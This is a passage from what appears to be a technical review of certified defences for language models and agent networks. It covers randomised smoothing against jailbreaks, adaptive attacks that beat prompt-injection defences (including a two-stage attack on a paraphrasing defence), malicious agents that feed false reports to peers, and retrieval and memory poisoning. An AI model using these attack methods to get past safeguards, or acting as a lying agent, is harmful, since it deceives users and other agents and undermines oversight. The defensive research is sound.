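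The second type of noise can't support a certificate against replaced words, because a certificate requires overlap between the noisy versions of the original word's embedding and those of its replacement. All the noisy versions of a word's embedding lie on one line through the origin, and those of a different word normally lie on another line, so the two sets have practically no overlap.

### Attackers who know the defence

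The results for RESTA come from prompts that other researchers had created to attack undefended models. Robey and colleagues went further and tried to adapt GCG to SmoothLLM. GCG needs gradients, which indicate how a small change to the input would affect the model's output, but SmoothLLM's random changes and vote have none. They therefore optimised the attack against a substitute that randomly changes tokens instead of characters, then used the resulting strings on SmoothLLM. These strings were no more successful than ordinary GCG strings.

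This is weak evidence of robustness. The missing gradients are a problem for GCG, but an attacker can choose a method that doesn't use them, such as PAIR, which needs only the model's answers. Chen and colleagues likewise doubted the good results of random masking in their own tests.

Ji and colleagues ran PAIR and AutoDAN directly against defended models, so that the attacks could adapt to the models' responses. They used 50 harmful requests. The table gives attack success rates on Vicuna.

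| Defence | PAIR, ready-made | PAIR, direct | AutoDAN, ready-made | AutoDAN, direct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 76% | 100% | 90% |
| SmoothLLM, swaps | 46% | 48% | 56% | 56% |
| Semantic smoothing | 20% | 34% | 26% | 42% |
| Erase-and-check | 10% | 28% | 2% | 60% |

The ready-made attacks had all succeeded on the undefended model, whereas the direct PAIR attack succeeded only 76% of the time. Semantic smoothing therefore reduced PAIR's success rate to a fifth of its undefended level when the attack was ready-made, but only to a little under half when it was direct. Erase-and-check did far worse against AutoDAN when the attack could respond to the defence. Erase-and-check's guarantee covers short additions, and neither PAIR nor AutoDAN has to stay within them.

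Even these direct attacks were existing programs that nobody had redesigned to exploit weaknesses in smoothing. Nasr and colleagues set a stricter standard for adaptive attacks. The attacker may use any method and a large amount of computing power, and a defence that fails against any one such attack is not robust. They consider gradient-based attacks on language models unreliable and recommend methods that work directly on text. No smoothing defence has passed such a test in the experiments described here.

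Six of the 12 defences they broke rely on prompts or on extra training, and none of these six uses smoothing:

- Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, which mark the trusted text or repeat the user's request.
- RPO, which adds an automatically optimised prompt to prevent jailbreaks.
- Circuit Breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign, which train the model on examples of attacks.

RPO's developers had optimised its prompt against known attacks, but new attacks against it succeeded up to 98% of the time. In the contest, human participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Nasr and colleagues saw no measurable difference between the types of attack that worked with the prompt-based defences and those that worked without them.

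Zhan, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Attacks Break Defenses Against Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Agents*, tested eight defences on agents that read text from outside sources. The agents ran on two small open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 3 8B, and the attacker had full access to the model and the defence. The eight defences were:

- two detectors for injected instructions, one a fine-tuned classifier and the other a prompted language model
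- a perplexity filter
- a warning to ignore outside commands
- markers around the output of tools
- a repetition of the user's request
- a paraphrase of the outside text
- extra training on attacks

None of these defences uses smoothing. Every adaptive attack succeeded more than half of the time. With no defence in place, the original attacks had succeeded 56% of the time on the Vicuna agent and 9% on the Llama agent. The fine-tuned detector recognised 61% of the original attacks, but only 1% of the adaptive attacks on Vicuna and 10% of those on Llama.

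Paraphrasing is the closest of the eight defences to smoothing, since it resembles semantic smoothing with one copy and no vote. Zhan and colleagues defeated it in two stages. They first found a string that makes the agent obey, then a second string that makes the paraphraser reproduce the first one. Defeating a vote would be harder because the attack would have to work on most of the copies, especially if they were rewritten in different ways, but this experiment doesn't show how much harder. The perplexity filter, which had worked well against GCG, failed against an attack that produces more natural text.

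Most of the smoothing experiments used models from 2023, which are far easier to jailbreak than current ones. The experiments also did not test injections that leave most of the answer intact. *On Task, Off Track* (Gong, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a recent benchmark, tested seven models with such injections. For example, a user asks for an announcement based on planning notes, and an instruction hidden in the notes changes the starting time from 10 to 11 o'clock. Meta-SecAlign-70B, a model trained to resist prompt injection, followed at least one of three conventional injections in 3.2% of cases. When the injections aimed at a plausible but incorrect answer, this rose to 36.7%.

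The researchers used fixed attacks and did not adapt them to each model, and the benchmark didn't include smoothing. But it points to a gap in the votes used by SmoothLLM and semantic smoothing. Their judges check for refusals or harmful content, and an announcement with the wrong starting time contains neither. Even if the injection worked on only one copy in ten, the vote would count that answer the same as the other nine, and the procedure could return it.

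## A simulation of smoothing across a network of agents

A smoothing certificate covers one model and one input. In a network, each agent's output becomes part of another agent's input, so a single false message can affect decisions several steps away. Researchers first applied certified smoothing to teams of agents in reinforcement learning, and later to language-model agents that have to agree on a number.

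### Certified teams in reinforcement learning

*Certified Policy Smoothing for Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Mu, Ruan and colleagues, 2022) applies smoothing to teams of neural networks that learned by trial and error to earn a shared reward in simple games. At each step, every agent receives a numerical observation and chooses an action. The attacker can shift each observation by a limited straight-line distance. The procedure adds Gaussian noise to the observations 10,000 times, and each agent takes the action it chose most often across these samples. The Gaussian theorem gives each agent a certified radius, and the smallest of these is the team's radius.

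Each certificate has a small probability α of being wrong. With N agents, the probability of at least one wrong certificate in a given step can be as high as Nα, and a game of T steps needs N × T certificates. Mu and colleagues set α to 1% for their teams. Four agents playing 25 steps need 100 certificates, so the upper bound on the probability of at least one wrong certificate reaches 100%, which provides no guarantee. If the errors were independent, that probability would be 63%.

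Dividing α by the number of certificates would solve this but make the radii smaller. Mu and colleagues instead used a standard statistical method that limits the expected share of wrong certificates among those issued. They also multiplied each agent's p-value, which measures how easily its vote could have come about by chance, by the importance of the agent's action to the team. An importance below 1 makes the test easier to pass, so the method's usual guarantee no longer follows.

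A changed action doesn't always reduce the team's reward, so Mu and colleagues also looked for a guaranteed minimum reward. Whenever they couldn't certify an agent's action, they followed the game along each of the agent's two most common actions, and took the lowest total reward among the resulting games as the minimum. The radius at these steps guarantees only that the two actions together keep more than half of the vote. A third action with 40% could still beat two with 30% each, so the minimum isn't fully proven either.

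In a game with four agents and σ = 0.1, one team had a certified radius of 0.036 and a guaranteed reward of 14. An attack reduced its reward to 14.4, which is close to the guarantee. The results also list a radius of 0.284 at σ = 0.06, which must be a misprint (probably for 0.0284), because 10,000 copies can't certify more than about 0.2 at that noise level.

The attacker in this research disturbs what the agents observe but doesn't control any of them, and the certificates don't cover messages between agents.

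### Two levels of smoothing

Hu, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Robustness of LLM-Driven Multi-Agent Systems through Randomized Smoothing*, applied smoothing to language-model agents that exchange numbers. Each agent has a state between 0 and 1, which can stand for a position, an opinion or a decision. In every round, agent i's language model, written here as Fᵢ, reads the agent's own state and its neighbours' reported states and chooses a new one:

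xᵢ(t + 1) = Fᵢ( xᵢ(t), reported states of i's neighbours )

The agents should end up with the same state. Hu and colleagues consider two threats:

- False reports: in each round, a malicious agent sends a false number with a certain probability and its true state otherwise. The false number differs from the true one by at most δ_max. The same description covers an outsider who intercepts and changes an honest agent's messages.
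- Hallucination: with a certain probability, an agent's model returns a number that doesn't follow from its input. There is no limit on how far off this number can be.

The defence smooths twice. An agent that needs a neighbour's state doesn't accept the first answer. It queries the neighbour many times, with small random changes to the neighbour's inputs, and uses a trimmed mean of the answers. A trimmed mean leaves out the most extreme values and averages the rest. The agent then makes its own decision in the same way. It puts all its inputs in a list z, runs its model on m noisy copies of the list, and takes

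new state = trimmed mean of F(z + ε₁), F(z + ε₂), …, F(z + εₘ)

where each ε is a list of normally distributed amounts with standard deviation σ.

To save model calls, the procedure chooses the number of copies in two stages. It first runs a small number m₁ and calculates the variance V of the outputs. It then runs

m₂ = min( cV/τ rounded up, m_max )

more copies, where the developer sets c, τ and the maximum m_max. In the simulations, Hu and colleagues used fixed variance thresholds to decide how many copies to add. If the first outputs agree closely, the procedure adds few copies, and if they are scattered, it adds more.

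### The number of model calls

Suppose ten agents have two neighbours each and every smoothed answer takes m copies. In each round, the agents need 10m calls for their own decisions and 20m to query their neighbours, or 30m in total. If each agent computed its smoothed state once and sent it to both neighbours, the total would fall to 20m. Without the defence, a round takes ten calls.

The table also gives the largest radius that each number of copies can certify at an error rate of 0.1%.

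| Copies per smoothed answer | Calls per round | Calls in 20 rounds | Largest radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 300 | 6,000 | 0.003σ |
| 100 | 3,000 | 60,000 | 1.50σ |
| 1,000 | 30,000 | 600,000 | 2.46σ |

Hu and colleagues run the calls in parallel and say that the running time then depends mainly on how long a single call takes. But an agent can't decide until its neighbours' answers arrive, and the second stage of sampling can't start until the first has finished, so a round with both stages at both levels takes at least four calls in succession. Running the calls in parallel also doesn't reduce the number of calls needed.

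### The ring and the drones

Hu and colleagues tested the defence on ten agents running on GPT-3.5 Turbo, now an old model. The agents formed a ring, so each could communicate only with its two neighbours. They ran the simulation once with only honest agents, once with malicious agents and no defence, and once with the same malicious agents and the defence.

The honest agents' final states differed from those in the honest run by an average of 0.1251 without the defence and 0.0129 with it. Their states also swung back and forth in the undefended run but were much steadier in the defended one.

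Hu and colleagues state that the defence reduced the deviation by 90.24%. Their formula, which compares the honest agents' averages, gives 89.7%, and rounding can't explain the difference. They describe the 90.24% as an average across the whole group, so it may include the malicious agents or be an average of the agents' individual percentage reductions. The difference is too small to affect the conclusion.

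The missing details matter much more. Hu and colleagues published the paper in the *Chinese Journal of Aeronautics*, which accepted it in June 2025, and Hu and three co-authors posted the accepted manuscript in July. Its text doesn't state:

- the noise level σ, the number of copies or the share of outputs that the trimmed mean leaves out
- how many agents were malicious, how often they lied and by how much
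- how many rounds the agents played, or whether anyone repeated the runs

Without σ, readers can't calculate a certified radius from a vote share, and the manuscript doesn't report one for any agent. The final deviation of the undefended states also depends on the number of rounds, because those states were still moving when the run stopped.

Repeated runs are necessary because language models don't behave the same way every time. In *Can AI Agents Agree?*, Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer (2026) ran each version of a similar game 25 times, using two Qwen3 models. Even without malicious agents, only 41.6% of 600 runs ended with all agents agreeing on one of their starting numbers. Success was rarer still when one to four malicious agents joined eight honest ones. Most failed runs timed out, and groups seldom settled on an invalid number.

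The average deviation might not reveal a failure of this kind, since agents can all end near the states from the honest run without agreeing with one another. Hu and colleagues also didn't report a run with the defence and no malicious agents, which would show how much the defence impairs an honest group. Berdoz and colleagues found that even a warning in the prompt that malicious agents might be present lowered the larger model's success rate in honest groups from 75.4% to 59.1%.

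In the other simulation, ten drones flew in formation through an airspace of 2,000 by 2,000 by 1,000 metres. Malicious drones reported false positions, and the formation broke up as their neighbours made unnecessary manoeuvres to avoid them. With the defence, the flight paths looked much like those in the run without malicious drones. Hu and colleagues show this in pictures but give no measurements, so the simulation illustrates the idea but adds little evidence. They recommend testing on real hardware before anyone relies on the method in flight.

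### What the theorem covers

The theorem divides an agent's possible outputs into regions, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2. Whether an output lies in a given region is a yes-or-no question, so the Gaussian proof applies. The most common region stays the same for any change to the inputs smaller than the certified radius. This applies the earlier theorem correctly, but it leaves out several things that the defence needs.

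The inputs are numbers, so the certificate does not cover injected text. A malicious agent that reports 0.45 instead of 0.42 changes the input by 0.03, but the effect of a message telling the next agent to ignore its other neighbours cannot be measured on this scale. If the software accepts only a number between 0 and 1 from each neighbour, no instruction can get through, but the format check would block it even without smoothing.

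The certificate also applies to the region where noisy outputs fall most often, but the agent sends a trimmed mean, which can lie in a different region. Suppose the regions are the lower, middle and upper thirds of the scale, and 60% of the noisy outputs are 0.2 and 40% are 0.9. The theorem certifies the lower third with a radius of 0.25σ. If the trimmed mean leaves out 10% of the outputs at each end, the agent sends 0.46, which is in the middle third, although none of the outputs are. An attack within the radius could raise the trimmed mean to almost 0.55.

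Even for the region, the radius is often small. The agents in the earlier consensus experiments mostly moved to the average of all the numbers they saw. Suppose an agent averages its own state and two reports, σ is 0.1 and each region is 0.1 wide. If the average lies in the middle of a region, 61% of the noisy outputs fall in that region and 19% in each adjacent region. With exact vote shares, the radius is 0.059, so one neighbour could lie by up to 0.059, or both by up to 0.041 each, without changing the most common region. If the average lies on the border between two regions, the radius is zero.

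### Agents that always tell the same lie

Hu and colleagues argue that repeated querying exposes false reports because a lie would have to stay the same across many slightly different queries, but a malicious agent can easily manage this by ignoring the changes and answering 0.9 every time. Its answers then have no variance, so the two-stage rule adds the fewest possible copies, fewer than it adds for an honest agent whose output varies slightly.

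The second level of smoothing doesn't help either. The honest agent adds noise to the false 0.9, but the noise cancels out, so an agent that averages its inputs gives the same result as before.

Repeated querying does help against an agent that lies only some of the time, if it decides separately for each query whether to lie. The table shows the error in the estimated state after many queries when each lie adds 0.3 to the true number. The trimmed mean again leaves out the highest and lowest 10% of values.

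| Estimate | Lies in 30% of answers | Lies in every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.09 | 0.3 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.075 | 0.3 |
| Median | 0 | 0.3 |

In the simulation, the malicious agents lied with a certain probability, but the manuscript doesn't state whether the software made this random draw once per round or once per query. If it drew once per query, repeating the query would have removed much of the error even without added noise. In that case, the large improvement in the ring may have little to do with randomised smoothing.

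### Do disturbances fade from agent to agent?

Hu and colleagues extend the theorem from one agent to the network with two propositions. The first states that each smoothed agent passes on only part of a disturbance:

size after the agent ≈ size before × (1 − Φ(r/σ))

where r is the agent's certified radius. In a chain, the factors multiply, so a disturbance would shrink exponentially. Hu and colleagues describe Φ(r/σ) as the probability that the agent recognises the disturbance and filters it out, but they don't derive this.

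The formula fails at r = 0, where the theorem certifies nothing. Because Φ(0) is 0.5, the formula would still halve the disturbance at every agent, leaving less than 0.1% of it after ten agents.

If p_A is the share of noisy outputs in the most common region and the rest count as votes for a single other region, the radius is σΦ⁻¹(p_A), so Φ(r/σ) is p_A. The factor in the proposition is therefore the share of noisy outputs outside the most common region, which doesn't measure how far the agent's output moves. Suppose an agent copies its neighbour's number, the regions are 0 to 0.5 and 0.5 to 1, and σ is 0.1. If the neighbour reports 0.25, 99.4% of the outputs fall in the lower region, and by the formula, only 0.6% of a disturbance should survive. But if the neighbour reports 0.35 instead, the agent's smoothed output also rises by 0.1, so the whole disturbance survives.

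The proposition also describes a single disturbance travelling along a path, whereas a malicious agent can report a false value in every round. In a ring of ten averaging agents, one agent that always reports the same number eventually brings the other nine to that number. After the first few rounds, their remaining distance from it halves only about every 21 rounds, so a short simulation can make a ring look much safer than it is.

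According to the second proposition, the share of malicious agents a system can tolerate is proportional to the smallest certified radius divided by the largest lie. The proposition has no derivation, and without a constant of proportionality it doesn't give a number for any system. Taken literally, it would allow more than 100% of the agents to be malicious if their lies were small enough.

It also ignores who can communicate with whom. Suppose two malicious agents sit on opposite sides of the ring, with four honest agents between them on each side, and one always reports 0 while the other always reports 1. If the honest agents average their inputs, with or without smoothing, those on each side settle at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 and never agree.

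### What a valid proof would need

A proof for the whole network has to limit how far each agent's message can move, because the next agent receives the message and not the region. Median smoothing already gives such a limit, and the same argument works for a trimmed mean. After an attack of size ‖δ‖, the value below which a share q of the outputs falls lies between the clean values for the shares

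Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) − ‖δ‖/σ ) and Φ( Φ⁻¹(q) + ‖δ‖/σ )

Averaging these limits over the range of q that the trimmed mean uses gives limits for the trimmed mean. With 10% left out at each end and an attack of size σ/2, the limits depend on the clean outputs between the 3.7th and 96.3rd percentiles. The agent would still need to allow for sampling error.

The limit on one agent's output then becomes a limit on part of the next agent's input. For an agent that averages three numbers, an attack of size ‖δ‖ can move the median output by at most ‖δ‖/√3. If one neighbour sends a value that is false by s, the output moves by at most 0.58s. If all three inputs are off by s, the attack has size s√3, so the output moves by at most s. This proves that the disturbance never grows beyond the original error, but not that it fades. Fading can't be proved for averaging agents, because shifting all the inputs by the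 same amount shifts their average by that amount too.

Proving that a disturbance stops completely would require outputs that don't change. Suppose each agent took a vote on the regions and sent the midpoint of the winning one. If the lies in its input were smaller than its radius, it would send the same number as without an attack. If this were true of every honest agent in the first round, the honest messages going into the second round would be unchanged, and the same argument could be repeated for each later round. The argument would fail if any honest agent's radius were too small in any round, and the radius is close to zero near a border between regions.

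Midpoints can also prevent agreement. With regions 0.1 wide, an averaging agent at 0.45 whose neighbours are at 0.45 and 0.55 gets an average of 0.48. This is still in the region whose midpoint is 0.45, so the agent stays where it is.

Sampling errors can build up as well, because each agent sends an estimate from a limited number of copies. With σ = 0.1, the outputs of an averaging agent have a standard deviation of 0.058. If the agent sends the mean of ten copies, random error will typically move its message by about 0.018 each round, which is more than the final deviation of 0.0129 in the defended run.

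The last requirement, which Mu and colleagues had to deal with, concerns the total probability of a wrong certificate. The ring produces 30 smoothed answers per round, or 600 in 20 rounds. If each certificate has an error rate of 0.1%, the probability that at least one is wrong can be as high as 60%. Limiting it to 1% requires an error rate of one in 60,000 for each. With 100 copies that all agree, the stricter rate reduces the radius only from 1.50σ to 1.26σ. The total error probability is therefore easy to control, and the main gap in the proof is the missing limit on the messages.

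### Medians and resilient consensus

Hu and colleagues compared their defence only with no defence at all. The simplest alternative is for each agent in the ring to take the median of its own state and its neighbours' two reports. If one of the three numbers is false, the median still never falls outside the range of the other two, however large or consistent the lie is. This requires no noise and no model calls. But the agents can get stuck before they agree. If two neighbouring agents are at 0.2 and the next two are at 0.8, each has a neighbour with the same number, so none of the four will ever change its number.

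Research on computer networks with faulty members has produced more elaborate rules, with proofs that depend on how well connected the network is. These proofs allow for Byzantine members, which may behave in any way. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) applied this approach to language models. A network is r-robust if, for any two separate groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside it. If up to F of an agent's neighbours may be unreliable, the method requires an (F + 1)-robust network.

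A ring is only 1-robust, because if we cut it into two arcs of five, no agent has more than one neighbour outside its own arc. The method's conditions therefore don't allow for even one unreliable neighbour in a ring. This makes sense, because an agent that receives two conflicting reports can't tell from the numbers alone which one is false. A fair comparison with resilient rules would need a denser network, where Hu and colleagues' defence requires more calls. If all ten agents were connected to one another, each round would take 100m calls instead of 30m.

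Lee and colleagues propose SAC, the rating filter described earlier, which lets each agent ignore up to F of its neighbours' answers. It takes n(1 + 2T) calls for n agents and T rounds, or 410 for ten agents and 20 rounds. Smoothing with ten copies takes 6,000 in the ring. In a fully connected group of seven agents with one malicious member and two weak ones, the honest agents' majority answer was right on 78% of 100 mathematics problems with SAC and 49% with CP-WBFT, which filters by confidence.

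Lee and colleagues prove that every answer an agent keeps has a score at least as high as the lowest-scoring answer from a reliable agent. The agent assigns these scores using its own judgement, so a persuasive wrong answer can pass, and SAC did badly against the trained insider in Ju and colleagues' debates.

Other researchers proposed a median-type rule for language-model agents in July 2025, the same month as Hu and colleagues' manuscript. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (2025) describes a system in which several evaluators score each answer. The system takes the geometric median of the scores, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all of them. This method resists manipulation as long as most evaluators are honest.

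All such rules can wrongly discount an honest agent that looks like an outlier because it has information the others lack, as *When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) points out. If only one drone can see an obstacle, taking the median of the drones' proposed routes will discard its warning. Hu and colleagues' trimmed mean avoids this problem because it combines repeated answers from the same agent, but for the same reason it doesn't remove a lie that the agent repeats every time.

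### Certifying when a debate will settle

Khan and Dey (2026), in *Certifying Collective Reasoning in Multi-Agent Systems via Koopman Spectral Analysis*, certify a different property, the number of rounds after which a group will have stopped disagreeing. If two agents both move a fraction a of the way towards their average in every round, the difference between them is multiplied by 1 − a each round. In a larger group, disagreement has several components that shrink at different rates, and the slowest determines how long the debate takes.

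When agents pay more attention to those they already agree with, nobody can calculate these rates from the network alone. Khan and Dey therefore record some debates and fit a linear rule that predicts the measurements in each round from those in the round before. This rule approximates the Koopman operator, a standard tool for describing complicated systems in linear terms. From it they obtain λ, the factor by which the slowest component shrinks per round. Disagreement should fall below a share ε of its starting level after

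T = ln(1/ε) / (−ln λ) rounds

In one test, 15 recorded debates gave λ = 0.881, so for ε = 5% the deadline was round 24. The majority answer never changed after that round in 60 further debates, but with a sample of that size, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 5%. Only 67% of these stable answers, each chosen from four options, were correct.

The simulation used no language models. Each agent in these debates was a list of numbers, and a formula moved the lists towards one another. Khan and Dey leave tests on real debates for later.

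The deadline is also less certain than the word "certificate" suggests. The proof assumes that the sizes of the components of the starting disagreement add up to at most C times the total disagreement. Because the components can partly cancel out, their sizes always add up to at least the total, so C can't be less than 1. Khan and Dey set C to 1 and call this the worst case, but it is the most favourable value.

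In one experiment, the deadline was late enough in 23 of 24 versions of the simulation. In a later comparison on the same versions, it was late enough in all 24. Both compared the deadline with the average time 20 debates took to settle, so individual debates could have taken longer. In another test, agents paid so much attention to those like them that no debate settled within 200 rounds, although the formula gives a deadline of 175 rounds for the estimated λ of 0.983. Khan and Dey conclude that the method should not give a deadline when λ is this close to 1.

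They also leave malicious and faulty agents to future work. In the averaging groups described earlier, a stubborn insider doesn't stop the honest agents from agreeing with one another, so a group could meet its deadline by settling on the insider's number. Hu and colleagues criticise the earlier consensus experiments for lacking a proof that the agents will ever agree, but their own theorem doesn't prove this either. It limits how much a small lie can affect one agent's decision.

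## Certificates that count corrupted sources

A certificate that covers only six changed words is little use against an attacker who writes a whole comment. Other certificates hold whatever the attacker writes, at any length, as long as the number of sources the attacker controls stays within an assumed limit, called the corruption budget. A source can be a web page, a stored memory or an organisation.

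### A separate answer from each passage

*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduced RobustRAG, a defence for systems that search for passages and answer a question from them. These systems normally put all the passages into one context, where a single false passage can mislead the model about the rest. With RobustRAG, the model answers the question from each passage separately and the answers are then combined, so a corrupted passage can affect only one of the separate answers.

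For multiple-choice questions, a vote is enough. Suppose the search returns ten passages, and an attacker's passage displaces the lowest-ranked real one. If five of the nine remaining real passages support A and three support B, the attacker can only raise B to four votes, and A still wins. In general, the winner's lead among the remaining real passages must exceed the number of injected ones.

Free-form answers seldom match word for word, so RobustRAG counts keywords instead. It counts each keyword once per answer, discards the rare ones and asks the model to answer the question from the rest. If all ten passages produce an answer, a keyword must appear in at least two answers, so a word that only the attacker uses is discarded. The threshold falls when some passages contain nothing relevant and produce no answer. If only four real passages and the attacker's produce answers, a keyword needs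 to appear in just one, so the attacker's word is kept. The published certification procedure doesn't check for this case, so some of its keyword certificates may be wrong.

With Mistral-7B, a small open model, and one corrupted passage out of ten, RobustRAG had the following results on 100 questions about recent news:

| Type of question | Correct without an attack | Certified correct |
|---|---|---|
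| Multiple choice | 81% | 71% |
| Short answer, keywords | 71% | 38% |

An ordinary system answered 69% of the short-answer questions correctly, so separating the passages did not reduce accuracy here. In tests with actual injections on Llama 2, the attack success rate fell from 97% to 12%. The certified share drops to zero when five of the ten passages are corrupted.

As in the image tests, these percentages come from certifying clean examples with known answers, which a deployed system doesn't have.

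### Why N must exceed 2k

Suppose five sources state the account number for a payment, and an attacker controls two of them. If the honest sources give the true number and the other two give the attacker's, the true number wins by three votes to two. With only four sources, the vote would be tied, and nothing in the votes would show which pair was honest. If the attacker controls k of N sources, the honest ones win only if N − k > k, or N > 2k.

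The lead gives the same result. Without an attack, all five sources agree, so the lead is five. Each corrupted source moves one vote from the true number to the false one, which reduces the lead by two. Two corrupted sources leave a lead of one, and a third would reverse it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, apply this calculation to training data. They divide the data into separate portions, train a model on each and let the models vote. An altered example can change only one model's vote, so a lead of at least 2k + 1 withstands k altered examples.

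As with votes among agents, a majority of uncorrupted sources is not enough if some of them fail to give the right answer. Web pages often don't contain the answer, which is one reason RobustRAG's certified accuracy is well below its ordinary accuracy.

### Random subsets of an agent's memory

*SMSR* (Sharma, 2026) limits the number of false entries in an agent's memory. When the agent stores something, a server signs the entry with a secret key, and the agent later ignores entries without a valid signature. Someone who breaks into the database can add entries but can't sign them. In tests with 15 questions about an invented company's policies, the success rate of attacks using unsigned entries fell from 93–100% to 0%, which follows from the design because the model never sees an unsigned entry.

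A signature doesn't stop an ordinary user from telling the agent something false, since the agent signs whatever it stores from the conversation. Sharma therefore adds a form of randomised smoothing:

1. The agent retrieves the 20 signed entries most relevant to the question.
2. It draws five of them at random and answers the question from those.
3. It repeats this until it has five answers.
4. A judge, also a language model, labels each answer correct, malicious or neither, and the agent returns an answer with the most common label.

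If one of the 20 entries is false, each draw includes it with a probability of 25%. The proof assumes that every draw with the false entry gives a malicious answer, and that the attacker needs at least three such draws. The attack then succeeds with a probability of at most

δ = Σ C(5, i) 0.25ⁱ 0.75⁵⁻ⁱ, for i from 3 to 5

which is 10.4%, however long or persuasive the false entry is. *PRA-RAG* also draws random subsets, of three retrieved texts each, but combines the model's internal representations of them instead of voting, according to *PRA-RAG* (2026).

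The table gives the results for signed entries.

| Genuine entries | False entries | Success without the defence | With the defence | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 93.3% | 37.8% | 41.5% |
| 10 | 3 | 93.3% | 92.7% | 94.5% |
| 20 | 1 | not reported | 8.0% | 10.4% |
| 20 | 1, written by the agent itself | 65.3% | 5.3% | 10.4% |

Sharma reports a fall from 93–100% to 8.0%, but the first figure comes from the store with ten genuine entries and the second from the store with 20. The last row, where the attacker only talked to the agent and the agent wrote the false entry itself, is a fairer comparison. The defence works against one false entry in a large store but fails against three in a small one. Keeping the bound at or below 10% requires retrieving 21 entries if one is false, 39 if two are and 57 if three are.

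The vote has to count labels because counting identical answers favours the attacker. Malicious answers tend to repeat the same claim in the same words, while harmless ones vary in wording, so two malicious answers can beat three harmless ones. On one set of answers to the 15 questions, the attack succeeded 93.3% of the time when the vote compared exact text and 13.3% when it compared labels. The 13.3% was low by chance, since the attack's average success rate against the label vote was 37.8% over 30 repetitions.

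With three labels, however, an attacker may not need a majority. Five draws can produce a tie, with two malicious answers, two correct ones and one that is neither, and the proof doesn't account for this. If every such tie were possible and went to the attacker, the bound would rise from 10.4% to 36.7%. With seven draws, three malicious answers could win against two correct ones and two that are neither, so Sharma's 7.1% bound doesn't follow. When the attacker's entries in the smaller store were paraphrases of one another, the success rate was slightly above the bound for one, two and three entries. Each difference is small enough to be chance, but ties could also have contributed.

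The judge is a harder problem because it relies on each test question's correct answer and the attacker's intended answer, which a real company's system would not have. A judge that could recognise malicious answers without this information could reject them itself, making the vote unnecessary.

Accuracy on harmless questions fell from 90% to 85%. If Sharma divided the 80 harmless trials evenly among the four configurations, the drop is one question in 20. The defence also needs ten model calls per question instead of one. A-MemGuard, an earlier defence without a certificate, let through 3.8% of attacks in the store with 20 genuine entries. Sharma calls this comparable to 8.0%, but with 450 trials each, the difference is probably not due to chance.

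### Counting independent sources

A certificate that counts passages or entries treats each one as a separate source, even if an attacker who controls one organisation published several of them or honest organisations copied them from one another. *Certified Multi-Source Integrity for Structured Agent Actions* (Pandey, Jain and colleagues, 2026) instead counts control domains, which are parties that an attacker would have to corrupt separately. If a national sanctions list copies a United Nations entry, corrupting the United Nations entry changes both. The number of independent sources for a fact is the smallest number of domains that an attacker must corrupt to affect every record of it.

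The certifier checks actions such as payments, which consist of a payee, an account and an amount. The user's request fixes the type of action, the transaction and the permitted sources before the agent reads any outside text. A model then extracts values from each document separately, and the certifier compares these values.

The certifier can offer exact recovery, which means that it still finds the true value under attack, or safety with abstention, which means that it either finds the true value or takes no action. Safety with abstention requires fewer sources, because one honest source that reports a different value is enough to stop the action.

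| Corrupted domains | Domains needed for exact recovery | Domains needed for safety with abstention |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 |
| 2 | 5 | 3 |
| 3 | 7 | 4 |

Pandey and colleagues also prove that acting is safe if and only if exactly one action is feasible. If an action is right, every record that disagrees with it must be corrupted, so they call an action feasible if corrupting at most k domains could explain all of these records. When two actions are feasible, the same evidence fits two possible situations, and whichever action the certifier chooses is wrong in one of them, so it must abstain. When only one action is feasible, it is right in every situation with at most k corrupted domains. No safe certifier can act more often than this rule permits.

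Votes therefore can't protect a value that has only one source, because if that source might be corrupted, any other value is also feasible. Pandey and colleagues expect account numbers to often have only one source, so they require the account to match the payee's name at the bank and to appear on a trusted list.

### How rare corroboration is

Pandey and colleagues looked for independent sources in a collection of sanctions lists covering 70,966 entities. Only 14.9% of the entities had three or more issuing domains, the minimum for exact recovery when one domain is corrupted. Another 10.5% had two, and 74.6% had one. These counts are upper limits on the number of independent sources, because authorities that look independent may rely on the same information. The figures also cover only sanctions listings, and an ordinary invoice may have more or fewer independent records supporting it.

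Software packages had even less corroboration. Pandey and colleagues checked 450 packages from npm, a public registry, for three records of where the code came from: the registry's entry, a signed record of how the package was built, and a reference to the package in the source repository. About 16% seemed to have all three. But GitHub had produced the build record and hosted the repository, so an attacker who compromised GitHub could forge both the record and the reference, and no package had three independent sources.

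Two sources are enough to detect a registry that points to the wrong code, but not to decide which of them is right. Comparing sources would also not stop the planted package in the example of the web reader, summariser and coder. That package really does come from the attacker's repository, so honest records would agree about its origin, and they don't show whether the project needs it.

### Payments with five models

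Pandey and colleagues tested the certifier with five real models. They gave each model 80 payments, each supported by five documents. For 54 of the payments, one document contained an injection. They compared the certifier with an agent that read all the documents together and acted on its own conclusion.

| Model | Followed the injection when reading that document alone | Wrong payments without the certifier | With the certifier |
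|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 100% | 72% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 100% | 98% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 100% | 100% | 0% |

With five documents, the certifier usually recovered the right payment. With three documents and a rule that all must agree, it withheld payment whenever the injection had changed a value. For each model, there were no wrong payments in 54 attempts, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 5%. The theorem is therefore stronger evidence than the test, provided the theorem's assumptions hold.

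The test also provided a generous five independent documents for every payment. The certifier paid every new payee, although its own rule for accounts would have required them to be on the trusted list already. It apparently took a vote on the account as well, which would seldom be possible if most accounts have only one source. The injections were fixed texts, and Pandey and colleagues leave tests against attackers who adapt to live models for future work.

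### Restricting what untrusted text can influence

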